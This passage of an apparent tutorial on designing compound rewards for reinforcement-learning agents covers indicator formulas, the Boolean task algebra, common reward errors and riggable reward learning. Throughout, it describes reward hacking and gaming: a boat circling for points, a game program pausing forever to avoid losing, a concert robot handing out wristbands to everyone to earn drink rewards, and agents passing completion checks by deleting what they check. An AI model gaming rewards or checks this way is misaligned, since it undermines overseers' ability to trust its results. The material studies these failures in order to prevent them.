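$$R_a = -I_p - I_i$$

The two events can't both happen, because a robot that asked for ID never gets the wristband wrong. So the sum $I_p + I_i$ is also the indicator of "$p$ or $i$".

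The other reward is for the work at the bar. A drink earns 1 if the attendee has a wristband and loses 1 otherwise. This has the form of a compound reward, with $I_d$ as the reward if there is a wristband and $-I_d$ if there isn't:

$$R_d = I_w I_d + (1 - I_w)(-I_d) = I_d(2 I_w - 1)$$

Refusing a drink always gives $R_d = 0$. Expanding the formula gives $-I_d + 2 I_w I_d$, so a drink is worth −1 by itself and its interaction with the wristband adds 2.

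| What happened at the entrance | Drink | $I_p$ | $I_i$ | $I_w$ | $I_d$ | $R_a$ | $R_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks old enough, robot gives wristband, no penalty | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks old enough, robot gives wristband, no penalty | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks too young, robot refuses wristband, no penalty | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Looks too young, robot asks for ID, which is valid | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
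| Looks old enough, robot gives wristband, human removes it | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Looks too young, robot refuses wristband, human adds one | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

There are 24 full histories, counting two possible looks, six combinations of entrance action and outcome, and a drink or no drink. They produce only 12 of the 16 combinations of the four events, since $p$ and $i$ cannot both occur. Different polynomials can therefore give the same reward. For example, adding $5 I_p I_i$ to $R_a$ does not change the reward of any history.

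### Events that the history leaves uncertain

The robot's history shows whether the attendee had a wristband, but often not whether they were old enough. When the history doesn't show whether an event happened, the indicator is the probability of the event given the full history.

Let M be "the attendee is old enough", and suppose the attendee looked old enough, the robot gave a wristband and there was no penalty. An attendee who is old enough passes without a correction for certain, and one who is too young does so with probability 99/100, so Bayes' rule gives

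$$I_M = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{99}{100}} = \frac{200}{299} \approx 0.669$$

This is slightly more than the 2/3 from looks alone, because the absence of a penalty is weak evidence that the wristband was right. If the history had included a penalty or an ID check, we would know whether the wristband was right, and $I_M$ would be 0 or 1.

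Armstrong and O'Rourke use fractional indicators because fractions make it easy to add an event to a model. For example, a fair coin toss that nobody sees can be added without extra states by setting its indicator to 1/2 on every full history. Any function from full histories to the interval from 0 to 1 is the indicator of some event, because a coin can be weighted to land heads with the probability the function assigns to each history. Different events can have the same indicator. If the robot is the only source of drinks, "the robot hands over a drink" and "the attendee receives a drink" do.

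Fractional indicators weight a compound reward by probability. If the painting robot's order slip is smudged, and the probability that the order is for red is 0.7 given the history, then a red car is worth $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$, a blue car 0.6 and a mismatched car 1.

The formula for "not" still works, since the probability of "not X" is always $1 - I_X$. The product formula can fail. For example, "M and M" is just M, which has probability 0.669, but multiplying $I_M$ by itself gives about 0.447.

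It can also fail for two different events. Let C be "a human checked the ID", and take the same history as before. If there had been a check and the attendee had been too young, there would have been a penalty. So a check without a penalty means that the attendee was old enough, and the probability of "C and M" equals the probability of C:

$$I_{C \text{ and } M} = I_C = \frac{1}{100} \cdot \frac{200}{299} = \frac{2}{299} \approx 0.0067$$

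The product $I_C I_M$ is only about 0.0045. Worse, the product for "checked and too young" is about 0.0022, even though that combination is impossible on this history.

The product is correct when the two events are independent given the full history. The unseen coin toss is independent of the attendee's age, so "heads and old enough" has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{200}{299} = \tfrac{100}{299}$. The product is also correct if the history determines whether at least one of the events occurred, as it does for $w$ and $d$. Otherwise, the designer should use the probability of the combined event instead of the product. The formulas for "or" and "if" contain the same product and need the same correction.

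Averaging too early causes a similar mistake, even when the full history determines the value of every indicator. Suppose the robot gives wristbands to exactly those who look old enough, and drinks to exactly those who have a wristband. Before the attendee arrives, the probabilities of a wristband, a drink, and both are all 1/2. The expected value of $R_d$ is therefore $2 \cdot \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Multiplying the separate probabilities of a wristband and a drink to get the probability of both would give $2 \cdot \tfrac14 - \tfrac12 = 0$ instead. Computing the reward on each full history before taking the average avoids this mistake.

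### Combining learned skills: the Boolean task algebra

An agent that has a formula for a combined reward still has to work out how to earn it. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese via a small blue cheese and the best route via a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. In general, the agent has to combine the goals first and then plan or learn again.

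Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, found a class of tasks for which no new learning is necessary. Their agent has to reach a goal state, where the episode ends. They combine rewards as follows:

$$r_{X \text{ or } Y} = \max(r_X, r_Y), \qquad r_{X \text{ and } Y} = \min(r_X, r_Y), \qquad r_{\text{not } X} = r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r_X$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards that any task in the class gives for the same state and action. If the rewards at the goals are 0 and 1, these formulas give the same values there as the indicator formulas. But they also work on what the agent has learned, provided that:

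- all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions;
- the transitions are deterministic;
- the tasks' rewards differ only at the goal states.

The full laws of Boolean logic hold only if the reward at a goal also takes just two values, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted goals.

An ordinary value function gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each state, which isn't enough to solve the conjunction of two tasks. For example, a building might have four rooms with a goal in each. One task accepts either top room and another accepts either left room, so their conjunction accepts only the top-left room. From the bottom-right room, the agent has learned to go up for the first task and left for the second, and neither value contains any information about the top-left room.

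Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for each goal, with a large penalty for ending up at a different one. The table below uses their rewards of −0.1 per step and 2 at a wanted goal, with −0.1 at an unwanted goal and made-up distances:

| Goal | Steps away | Top | Left | Top and left (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 13 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Top-right | 7 | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
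| Bottom-left | 8 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Bottom-right | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The highest number in the last column is 0.7, so the agent walks the 13 steps to the top-left room, even though it has never trained on this task. In the same way, it can go to a room that is neither top nor left, or to one that is only top or only left. $K$ suitable base tasks give $2^{2^K}$ combinations, which is 16 for two tasks and 256 for three. In a simple video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares, or anything that was blue or square but not both.

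The task algebra is much narrower than the algebra of indicators because it describes only where an episode ends. The product of the indicators for "visited the top-left room" and "visited the bottom-left room" is 1 if the agent visited both. In the task algebra, their conjunction has no wanted goals, since an episode can't end in two rooms. Abel and Ho, who describe the algebra's assumptions as minor, suggest using it to combine "run the marathon" and "do not get injured". This example fits only if the state at the finish line records any injury that happened during the run.

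*Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) relaxes some of the assumptions by allowing arbitrary rewards at the goals. The meaning of "not" then depends on the highest and lowest rewards, and some laws of logic fail. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 2, a goal with reward 1 also has reward 1 under "not", so its reward under "X and not X" is 1 instead of 0.

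Random transitions are a more serious problem. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse and colleagues) bounds the performance of a transferred policy on a new task, but *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that exact composition can become unmanageable. In a two-goal version of its counterexample, two actions each lead to a different goal with a penalty of 0.5, and a third leads to either goal with equal probability and a penalty of 0.125. If both goals are wanted and each is worth 1, the third action is best, with an expected return of 0.875 against 0.5 for the others. But it reaches any particular goal only half the time, so an agent that combines values learned for single goals won't choose it. With more goals, every non-empty set of wanted goals can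 have its own best action, and the number of such sets grows exponentially. In the paper's experiments, though, which used a building with 16 goals and an agent that sometimes slipped in the wrong direction, composed policies stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and did worse as they became common.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also simplify the deterministic case. In the table above, each goal has only two possible values, one if it is wanted and one if it isn't. The bottom-left room, for instance, is worth 1.2 or −0.9 in every task. So the agent needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every goal is wanted and one in which none is. For any other task, it works out which goals are wanted and looks up the matching values. In their tests, training on additional base tasks didn't improve final performance.

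*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) handles tasks with several stages by combining the algebra with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of its tasks is to go to a button and then to a cylinder without entering a blue region. A skill for reaching the button isn't enough, because the shortest path may cross a blue region. The paper therefore adds a record of broken constraints to the agent's state, so that "at the button, having entered a blue region" and "at the button, having avoided blue regions" become different goals. The agent can then combine its skills for each stage and carry out the stages in order.

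## Errors in sums, products and negated events

A reward formula can be wrong for some histories that the agent will find, even if it is right for every history the designer considered. Each way of combining indicators has its own typical errors, which a small numerical example can usually expose.

### Sums: weights and overlaps

Suppose finishing a task (T) earns 1 and breaking a rule (V) costs 0.5:

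$$R = I_T - 0.5\, I_V$$

Finishing with a violation scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0, so an agent that can't finish cleanly breaks the rule. It may break the rule even when it could finish cleanly. For example, if the clean method works 40% of the time and a rule-breaking shortcut always works, the clean method has an expected score of 0.4 and the shortcut 0.5.

With a penalty above 1, the agent will never choose a method that is certain to break the rule, because the task is worth at most 1. But it will still take risks. At a penalty of 1.5, a method that succeeds 90% of the time and breaks the rule 20% of the time is worth $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, which is more than 0.4. A penalty of 100 can make the agent too cautious. If the most careful method succeeds 90% of the time and has a 1% risk of a violation, it is worth $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so the agent does nothing.

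The right penalty also depends on the environment. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two routes to a goal. The first always passes through a bad state once. The second avoids bad states, except that with probability $p$ the agent slips into one and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is right for any $p$ below 1.

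Let the goal be worth 1, the penalty for each step in a bad state be $r$, and the discount be 0.8. Up to a common factor, the first route is worth $0.8 - r$. The second is worth $0.8(1-p) - 5pr$, since a penalty that recurs forever adds up to $r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 5r$. At $p = 0.1$, the agent takes the second route if $r$ is above 0.16. At $p = 0.3$, no penalty makes the agent take the second route, because raising $r$ lowers that route's value more than the first's.

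Littman and colleagues fix this by recording whether the agent has already met a bad state. If only the first encounter carries the penalty $r$, any penalty above 0.34 is enough at $p = 0.3$, but it has to be above 7.2 at $p = 0.9$. The designer can remove this dependence on $p$ by rewarding the goal only on histories without a bad state. The first route is then worth 0 and the second $0.8(1-p)$. This requires one bit of memory and makes the reward a product, which has problems of its own.

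Overlapping events cause a different error. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 if its camera records a handover and 1 if the customer signs, and the designer meant both as evidence of the same delivery. A delivery with both earns 2. If collecting a return is worth 1.5 and there is time for only one job, the robot makes the delivery when it should collect the return. The "or" formula, $I_X + I_Y - I_X I_Y$, reduces the delivery's reward to 1, but it also removes any reason to get a signature once the camera has recorded the handover. If the signature should add 0.2 in that case, the coefficient of the product should be −0.8 instead of −1.

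A designer can spot overlaps by rewriting the sum as separate cases. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that rewarding $p$ with 3 and $q$ with 2 is equivalent to giving 5 for both, 3 for $p$ alone and 2 for $q$ alone. The designer can then see the total reward for the combination and decide whether it is too high.

### Events that can repeat

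If a reward counts how often something happens, the agent may repeat it instead of finishing the task. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

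In a made-up example, a course has ten targets worth 1 each and a finish worth 5, for a total of 15. If a lap of the lagoon hits three targets in ten steps, then 100 steps of circling earn 30. Replacing each count with the indicator of "hit this target at least once" reduces the reward for circling to 3 and leaves the reward for the full course at 15.

Thiébaux and colleagues give formulas in temporal logic for this and similar cases. In indicator notation, let $f_t$ be 1 if the event happens at step $t$. Then

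$$\text{first time only: } f_t \prod_{i<t} (1 - f_i) \qquad\quad \text{only after } k \text{ steps without it: } f_t \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - f_{t-i})$$

Rewarding an event only the first time it occurs requires one extra bit of memory per event. With ten such events, the number of states the agent must distinguish grows by a factor of up to 1,024.

The second formula is for events that should recur. One of the paper's examples is a care robot that makes sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Rewarding every pill would encourage an overdose, and rewarding only the first would end the treatment. With hourly steps and $k = 7$, the robot receives the reward for a pill only if the patient took none in the previous seven hours. An extra pill taken within those seven hours brings no reward and restarts the wait.

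A similar mistake is to use "has happened" in a reward that the agent collects at every step. This indicator stays at 1 once the event occurs, so a reward of 7.3 adds up to 73 over ten steps. After the event, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode.

DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps meant to make a task easier to learn. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the reward for each step equals the change in some score of the state, such as the fraction of the course completed. Without discounting, the boat then earns a total of zero for a full circle because it ends where it began. The agent needs no extra memory if it can see its position, but the designer has to find a suitable score.

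More recent work tries to limit the damage when the designer has missed such an error. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) trains the agent to earn the reward while staying close to a reference behaviour, and reports that this outperforms earlier methods in realistic settings. If the reference is ordinary racing, for example, a boat would have to depart far from it to circle in a lagoon. The method needs a reasonably good reference to start from.

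### Products: no partial credit and no order

A product of indicators is 1 only if every event happens, and 0 otherwise. If there are ten independent events and an untrained agent achieves each half the time, it gets the reward in $1/2^{10}$ of its episodes, or about 1 in 1,000. The rest of the time it gets zero, whether it achieved nine events or none, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

The usual correction is to add credit for the parts, as in the weighted checklists that developers use to score language models. For example, each event could earn 0.05 and all ten together another 0.5. But this may change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always achieves the same nine events, while another achieves all ten 40% of the time and none otherwise. Under the product, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.4. With partial credit, the first is worth 0.45 and the second is still worth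 0.4, so the policy that never achieves all ten events is now preferred.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the "and" but lets each condition hold to a degree between 0 and 1. The combination gets the lowest degree, so conditions at 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4. In the paper's experiments, agents with these graded rewards did at least as well as agents with true-or-false rewards, and in some environments they completed more of the task and learned faster. The benefit comes from the degrees, since for 0-or-1 events the minimum equals the product and is just as sparse. The designer therefore has to supply a meaningful degree for each condition, and the agent still gets credit only for improving the worst one.

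Products also ignore order. On the history "quiet, serve, request, wait, quiet", the product for "somebody asked and the robot served" is 1, although the robot served before anybody asked. Suppose a request comes with probability 1/2, but only after the robot's last chance to act, and the beans for each cup subtract 0.2 from the reward. Under the product, serving in advance has an expected value of $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so the robot makes coffee that goes cold before anyone wants it.

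The designer can restore the order by rewarding each cup when it is served, as the step-by-step coffee formula does. This requires one bit of memory to record whether a request is open.

The unordered product can't be given as a reward at the moment of serving, because its value may depend on a later request. Thiébaux and colleagues call such formulas "reward-unstable" and exclude them from their method. If a reward has to wait until the end of the episode, the designer should check whether the formula is missing an ordering condition.

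### Gates and negative rewards

A gate multiplies a whole reward by the indicator of "no violation":

$$R = (1 - I_V)\, R_0$$

This means a violation wipes out the agent's losses as well as its earnings. Let $R_0$ be 1 for a delivery minus 0.1 for each minute it takes. A delivery in 3 minutes earns 0.7. In heavy traffic it takes 16 minutes and earns −0.6, so the robot would do better to break a rule and get 0. It has this incentive only when a delivery takes more than 10 minutes, so tests in light traffic won't reveal it.

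The correction is to add a constant inside the gate that makes every clean history positive:

$$R = (1 - I_V)(R_0 + c)$$

If episodes last at most 20 minutes, $R_0$ is never below −2, and $c = 2.1$ is enough. The slow delivery now earns 1.5, the worst clean history earns 0.1, and any history with a violation earns 0.

Expanding the formula gives $(1 - I_V)R_0 + c - c\,I_V$, so the shift amounts to a penalty of $c$ for a violation, which changes how much risk the agent will accept. For example, a 3-minute route with a 20% risk of a violation has an expected reward of 0.56 before the shift and 2.24 after it. An 8-minute route with no risk goes from 0.2 to 2.3, so the robot switches to the slower route. The designer may welcome this change, but should consider it when choosing $c$. The shift must also be a single constant for the whole episode, because adding 0.1 per minute instead would cancel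 the penalty for lateness.

Even after the shift, once the robot has broken the rule, its total is 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to complete the delivery or avoid a second violation. A separate penalty for each further violation gives it a reason to avoid more violations, but not to complete the delivery.

Adalat and Belardinelli use a step-by-step version of the gate. After a safety violation, their monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode. Zero is low enough in their setting as long as the weights are positive, because the scores it replaces can't be negative. If the task also penalizes time, the fixed reward must be lower than anything the agent could otherwise expect.

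### "Never X"

The reward $1 - I_X$, for never doing X, is easiest to earn by doing nothing. Let X be "the robot broke a dish", with a 1% risk for each dish it washes. The expected reward is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ for washing twenty dishes and 1 for washing none. Ending the episode before the first dish also gives a reward of 1. If the robot instead gets a small reward for each step without a breakage, it can increase its total by stalling to make the episode longer.

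In 2013, a program for playing old Nintendo games stalled in this way. It had no explicit rule against losing. It looked for button presses that raised the numbers in the game's memory that had gone up while a human played. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Forbidding the pause button would also have prevented a useful pause in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused in a difficult position, searched for a better plan, then resumed and killed three monsters.

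The usual correction is to make the reward also depend on the work. If C is "all twenty dishes are clean", then $I_C(1 - I_X)$ has an expected value of at most 0.82 for washing and 0 for waiting. But this product is again all-or-nothing. Alternatively, each clean dish could add 0.1 to the reward and a breakage could subtract 1, but then the designer has to choose weights again.

Timing is also a problem, because a single breakage violates "never X" immediately, but success can't be confirmed until the episode ends. To give the agent earlier feedback, the designer can subtract 1 when X happens. Without discounting, the best policies stay the same. With a discount of 0.99, a breakage at step 100 lowers the return by only $0.99^{100} = 0.37$, so the agent has a reason to put off risky dishes.

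### "If X then Y", and a test for empty success

"If somebody asks ($X$), serve them ($Y$)" has the indicator $1 - I_X + I_X I_Y$, which is 1 whenever nobody asks. Suppose somebody asks half the time and the robot serves 80% of those who ask. Its expected reward is 0.9, but it can get 1 by parking where nobody can find it. Using $I_X I_Y$ as the reward instead gives the robot an incentive to get people to ask, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot gains by handing out wristbands.

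Engineers who generate software automatically from specifications know this problem well, because a typical specification has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does its job". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set out four goals for handling such assumptions well and argue that every earlier method falls short on at least one.

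Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, offers a test for vacuity. A specification holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system that never receives a request. It cites hardware engineers' experience that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem.

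The test replaces one part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then scores the history again. That constant is 0 for a part that helps satisfy the formula when true, and 1 for a part that hinders it. In "if X then Y", setting $I_Y$ to 0 leaves $1 - I_X$. If the history still scores 1, its original score did not depend on Y.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applies this to learned policies. In its main example, an agent crosses a frozen lake to a goal, must avoid holes, and must visit a "reset" square if it ever visits an "act" square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both squares and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same task reward. When the test makes "reset" impossible, the first path fails and the second still passes, which shows that the reset clause had no effect on the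 second path.

For a policy that takes many paths, Bacchiani defines a vacuity score, the share of successful episodes in which the clause made no difference. If "reset" mattered in 30 of 100 successes, the score is 0.7. He also computes the lowest score any sufficiently successful policy could have. A high minimum means the environment forces the vacuity, whereas a low one means the agent could have exercised the clause but didn't.

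Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can be a misleading way to measure the clause's influence, because the same policies may be perfect under both versions. For example, the path that visits "act" and then "reset" earns full reward with or without the reset clause, so a difference between two trained agents may only reflect how each chose among equally good policies.

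Vacuous checks are also common in software for AI agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examined automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work. It found 47 that an agent could pass by deleting what they were supposed to check, and all 47 had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for patterns from its own list of known sources, so it never examined a made-up case from an unknown source. Requiring the item to exist stops an agent from passing a check by deleting it.

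A designer can look for some of these faults before building an agent. According to *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, a specification is inherently vacuous if a simpler one is equivalent to it. For example, the indicator of "if the robot serves, it serves or waits" is 1 on every history, so the designer can remove that condition.

Vacuity checking has clear limits:

- It can't find what the specification leaves out. If no clause mentions spilled coffee, no replacement will reveal the spill. Ball and Kupferman add that the designer has probably overlooked the same behaviour.
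- A vacuous success may be what the designer wanted. The best way to satisfy "if you spill something, clean it up" is not to spill anything.
- A robot that spills coffee in order to earn a reward for cleaning passes the test, since the clause matters in every episode.
- A check may use a value that the agent itself supplied. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three such cases and treat them as a separate kind of defect, because nothing is missing.
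- The result depends on the histories tested. A clause may look idle only because no test triggered it, in which case the designer needs more tests.

*Vacuity in synthesis* adds that the standard definition of vacuity may be too coarse for systems that a tool builds directly from the specification. A reward-trained agent is in effect such a system.

### Histories to score by hand

The designer can catch most of these errors by scoring a few pairs of histories before training. In each pair below, the second history should score higher, but the faulty formula gives it an equal or lower score. If it isn't obvious which history in a pair should score higher, the designer needs to decide what the goal is before changing the formula.

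| Error | Should score lower | Score | Should score higher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty too small | Task finished with a violation | 0.5 | Nothing done | 0 |
| Double counting | Handover, recorded and signed | 2 | Return collected | 1.5 |
| Repeatable event | 100 steps of circling | 30 | Race finished, each target hit once | 15 |
| No partial credit | None of ten parts done | 0 | Nine of ten parts done | 0 |
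| No order | Cup served, then a request | 0.8 | No cup, then a request | 0 |
| Gate on a negative reward | 16-minute delivery with a violation | 0 | 16-minute delivery, no violation | −0.6 |
| "Never X" by doing nothing | No dishes washed | 1 | Twenty dishes washed, none broken | 1 |
| "If X then Y" by preventing X | Robot hides, nobody can ask | 1 | Somebody asks and gets coffee | 1 |

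## Finding conditions the agent can manipulate

Scoring histories by hand finds formulas that rank outcomes wrongly. A conditional reward can pass that test and still fail, because the agent may be able to change whether the condition holds. If the reward is higher in one case than in the other, the agent has a reason to do so. For example, the concert robot in Armstrong and O'Rourke gets more reward at the bar from people with wristbands, and it also hands out the wristbands.

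### Riggable and unriggable events

Suppose the interaction has reached history $h$ and the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there. The probability of an event X is then the expected value of its indicator:

$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h, \pi)\, I_X(h_n)$$

X is unriggable if, after every history $h$, this number is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

We can test whether an event is riggable by working backwards from the end of the episode. For each history just before the last action, we compute the expected value of the event's indicator under each action the agent could take. If these values are all equal, we record the common value for that history and move back one step. If they differ at any history, the event is riggable.

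Comparing a few simple policies from the start can miss a condition the agent can manipulate. Suppose a robot watches a coin land and then calls heads or tails, and X is the condition that the call is right. "Always heads" and "always tails" each make X true half the time. But once the robot has seen the coin, one call makes X certain and the other makes it impossible.

At the concert, take an attendee who looks too young, and who is therefore old enough with probability 1/3. The table gives the probability of two events after each possible first action:

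| First action | Attendee has a wristband | Attendee is old enough |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 149/150 | 1/3 |
| Refuse one | 1/300 | 1/3 |
| Ask for ID | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The wristband is riggable. If the robot gives an attendee one, they keep it unless they are too young (probability 2/3) and a human checks them (probability 1/100), so the probability that they keep it is $1 - \tfrac{2}{300} = \tfrac{149}{150}$.

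The attendee's age is unriggable, although the robot can affect how much it learns about that age. Asking for ID moves the indicator to 1 a third of the time and to 0 otherwise. Giving a wristband leads to a penalty with probability 2/300. A penalty moves the indicator to 0, and otherwise the indicator rises slightly to 100/298. The indicator's average value is 1/3 in both cases.

A riggable event is a problem only when the designer meant it as a condition that determines what the agent should do, and the agent can treat it as a goal instead. "The attendee got a drink" has to be riggable, because serving drinks is the robot's job.

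How strong the incentive is depends on the gap between the two sides. If the condition is settled before the rest of the work begins, raising its probability by $\Delta$ gains the agent

$$\Delta \times (\text{best expected reward with the condition} - \text{best without it})$$

minus whatever the manipulation costs. At the bar, the best the robot can do is 1 with a wristband and 0 without, so the gap is 1.

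### The wristband arithmetic

Under the entrance reward alone, $R_a = -I_p - I_i$, the robot gives a wristband to an attendee who looks old enough. The wristband is wrong one time in three, and a human catches the mistake one time in a hundred, so the expected penalty is 1/300. The expected penalty is 2/300 for refusing and 1 for asking for ID. If the attendee looks too young, the penalties for giving and refusing swap, so the robot refuses.

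Under the bar reward, $R_d = I_d(2I_w - 1)$, the robot serves people who have wristbands and nobody else. Each reward therefore produces the intended behaviour in the job it was written for.

Now add them together. If the robot still goes by looks at the entrance, its expected penalty is 1/300. Half the attendees end up with a wristband and each of these earns 1 at the bar, for a total of

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{300} = \tfrac{149}{300} \approx 0.497$$

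If it gives everyone a wristband, the attendee is too young half the time, and a human catches one in a hundred of those. So with probability 1/200 the robot gets a penalty and has nobody to serve, and otherwise it earns 1:

$$\tfrac{199}{200} - \tfrac{1}{200} = \tfrac{99}{100}$$

The second policy is worth almost twice as much. It also triples the share of attendees who drink under age, from 16.5% to 49.5%.

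The incentive is already there in $R_d$, so the sum doesn't create it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's result about $R_d$ alone covers only the serving. A robot with only $R_d$ would also give everyone a wristband at the entrance, because a wristband is worth 1 later and nothing discourages giving it. $R_a$ does discourage it, but by an expected 2/300 at most.

### How many checks would be enough?

If the human checks a share $c$ of attendees, giving everyone a wristband is worth $1 - c$, since each mistake the human catches incurs the penalty and loses the reward for the drink. Giving wristbands based on looks is worth $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{3}$. The two are equal at $c = \tfrac34$.

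| Share checked | Everyone gets a wristband | Robot goes by looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.497 |
| 25% | 0.750 | 0.417 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 75% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.167 |

Above 75%, going by looks is the best policy. The incentive remains, because a wristband is still worth 1 at the bar, but the risk of a penalty outweighs it. The humans are also doing most of the checking that the robot was supposed to spare them.

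A larger penalty looks cheaper. Keep the check rate at 1% and let each mistake that a human catches cost $k$. For an attendee who looks too young, the three actions are worth

$$\text{give: } 1 - \frac{1+k}{150} \qquad \text{refuse: } \frac{1-k}{300} \qquad \text{ask for ID: } -\frac23$$

Giving the wristband is best until $k$ reaches 249, and asking for ID is best above that. Refusing is never best, so no penalty at this check rate restores the policy the robot follows under $R_a$ alone. The designer might be happy with a robot that asks for ID, but would have to set the penalty at about 250 times the value of a drink to get one.

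### Rewards that the agent learns along the way

Some agents don't start with a settled reward and instead learn it from people while they act. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function $R_i$ a probability once the history is complete. The agent then maximises the average:

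$$R(h_n) = \sum_i P(R_i \mid h_n)\, R_i(h_n)$$

This is a compound reward with probabilities in place of the indicators, and it can fail in the same way.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. The process is riggable, meaning that the expected reward function depends on the policy.

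Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter standard. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment, outside the agent's control, fix the probability of each reward function, and the history only provides evidence about those facts. Whether the child's process meets either standard depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Can the child rig the process? | Can the child influence it? |
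|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | yes | yes |
| Each parent's answer is a separate fair coin flip | no | yes |
| The parents agree, on either career with probability 1/2 | no | no |

If separate coin flips determine the parents' answers, the probability of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on which parent the child asks, so no prior fact determines it.

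A chess example from the same paper shows how that can do damage. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions. The probability of "white should win" is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the event passes the riggability test. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. The test compares only probabilities, so it doesn't detect a change in which reward goes with which situation.

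Riggable processes have a stranger failure. Return to the child who knows both answers, and subtract 1 from both rewards for asking the mother:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if banking is the goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if medicine is the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child ends up with | banking | medicine |
| Reward the child counts | 9 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better for both goals, because asking her earns a reward of 9 rather than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that the best policy under every riggable process does so for some relabelling of the reward functions.

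They also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. This offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may involve odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, and the agent's best behaviour is unchanged.

In a small gridworld version, where each turn reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", it learned not to ask. With its reward still split evenly between the two goals, it collected the money and received 4.9. Under the doctor reward, this earned −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already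 predict, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.

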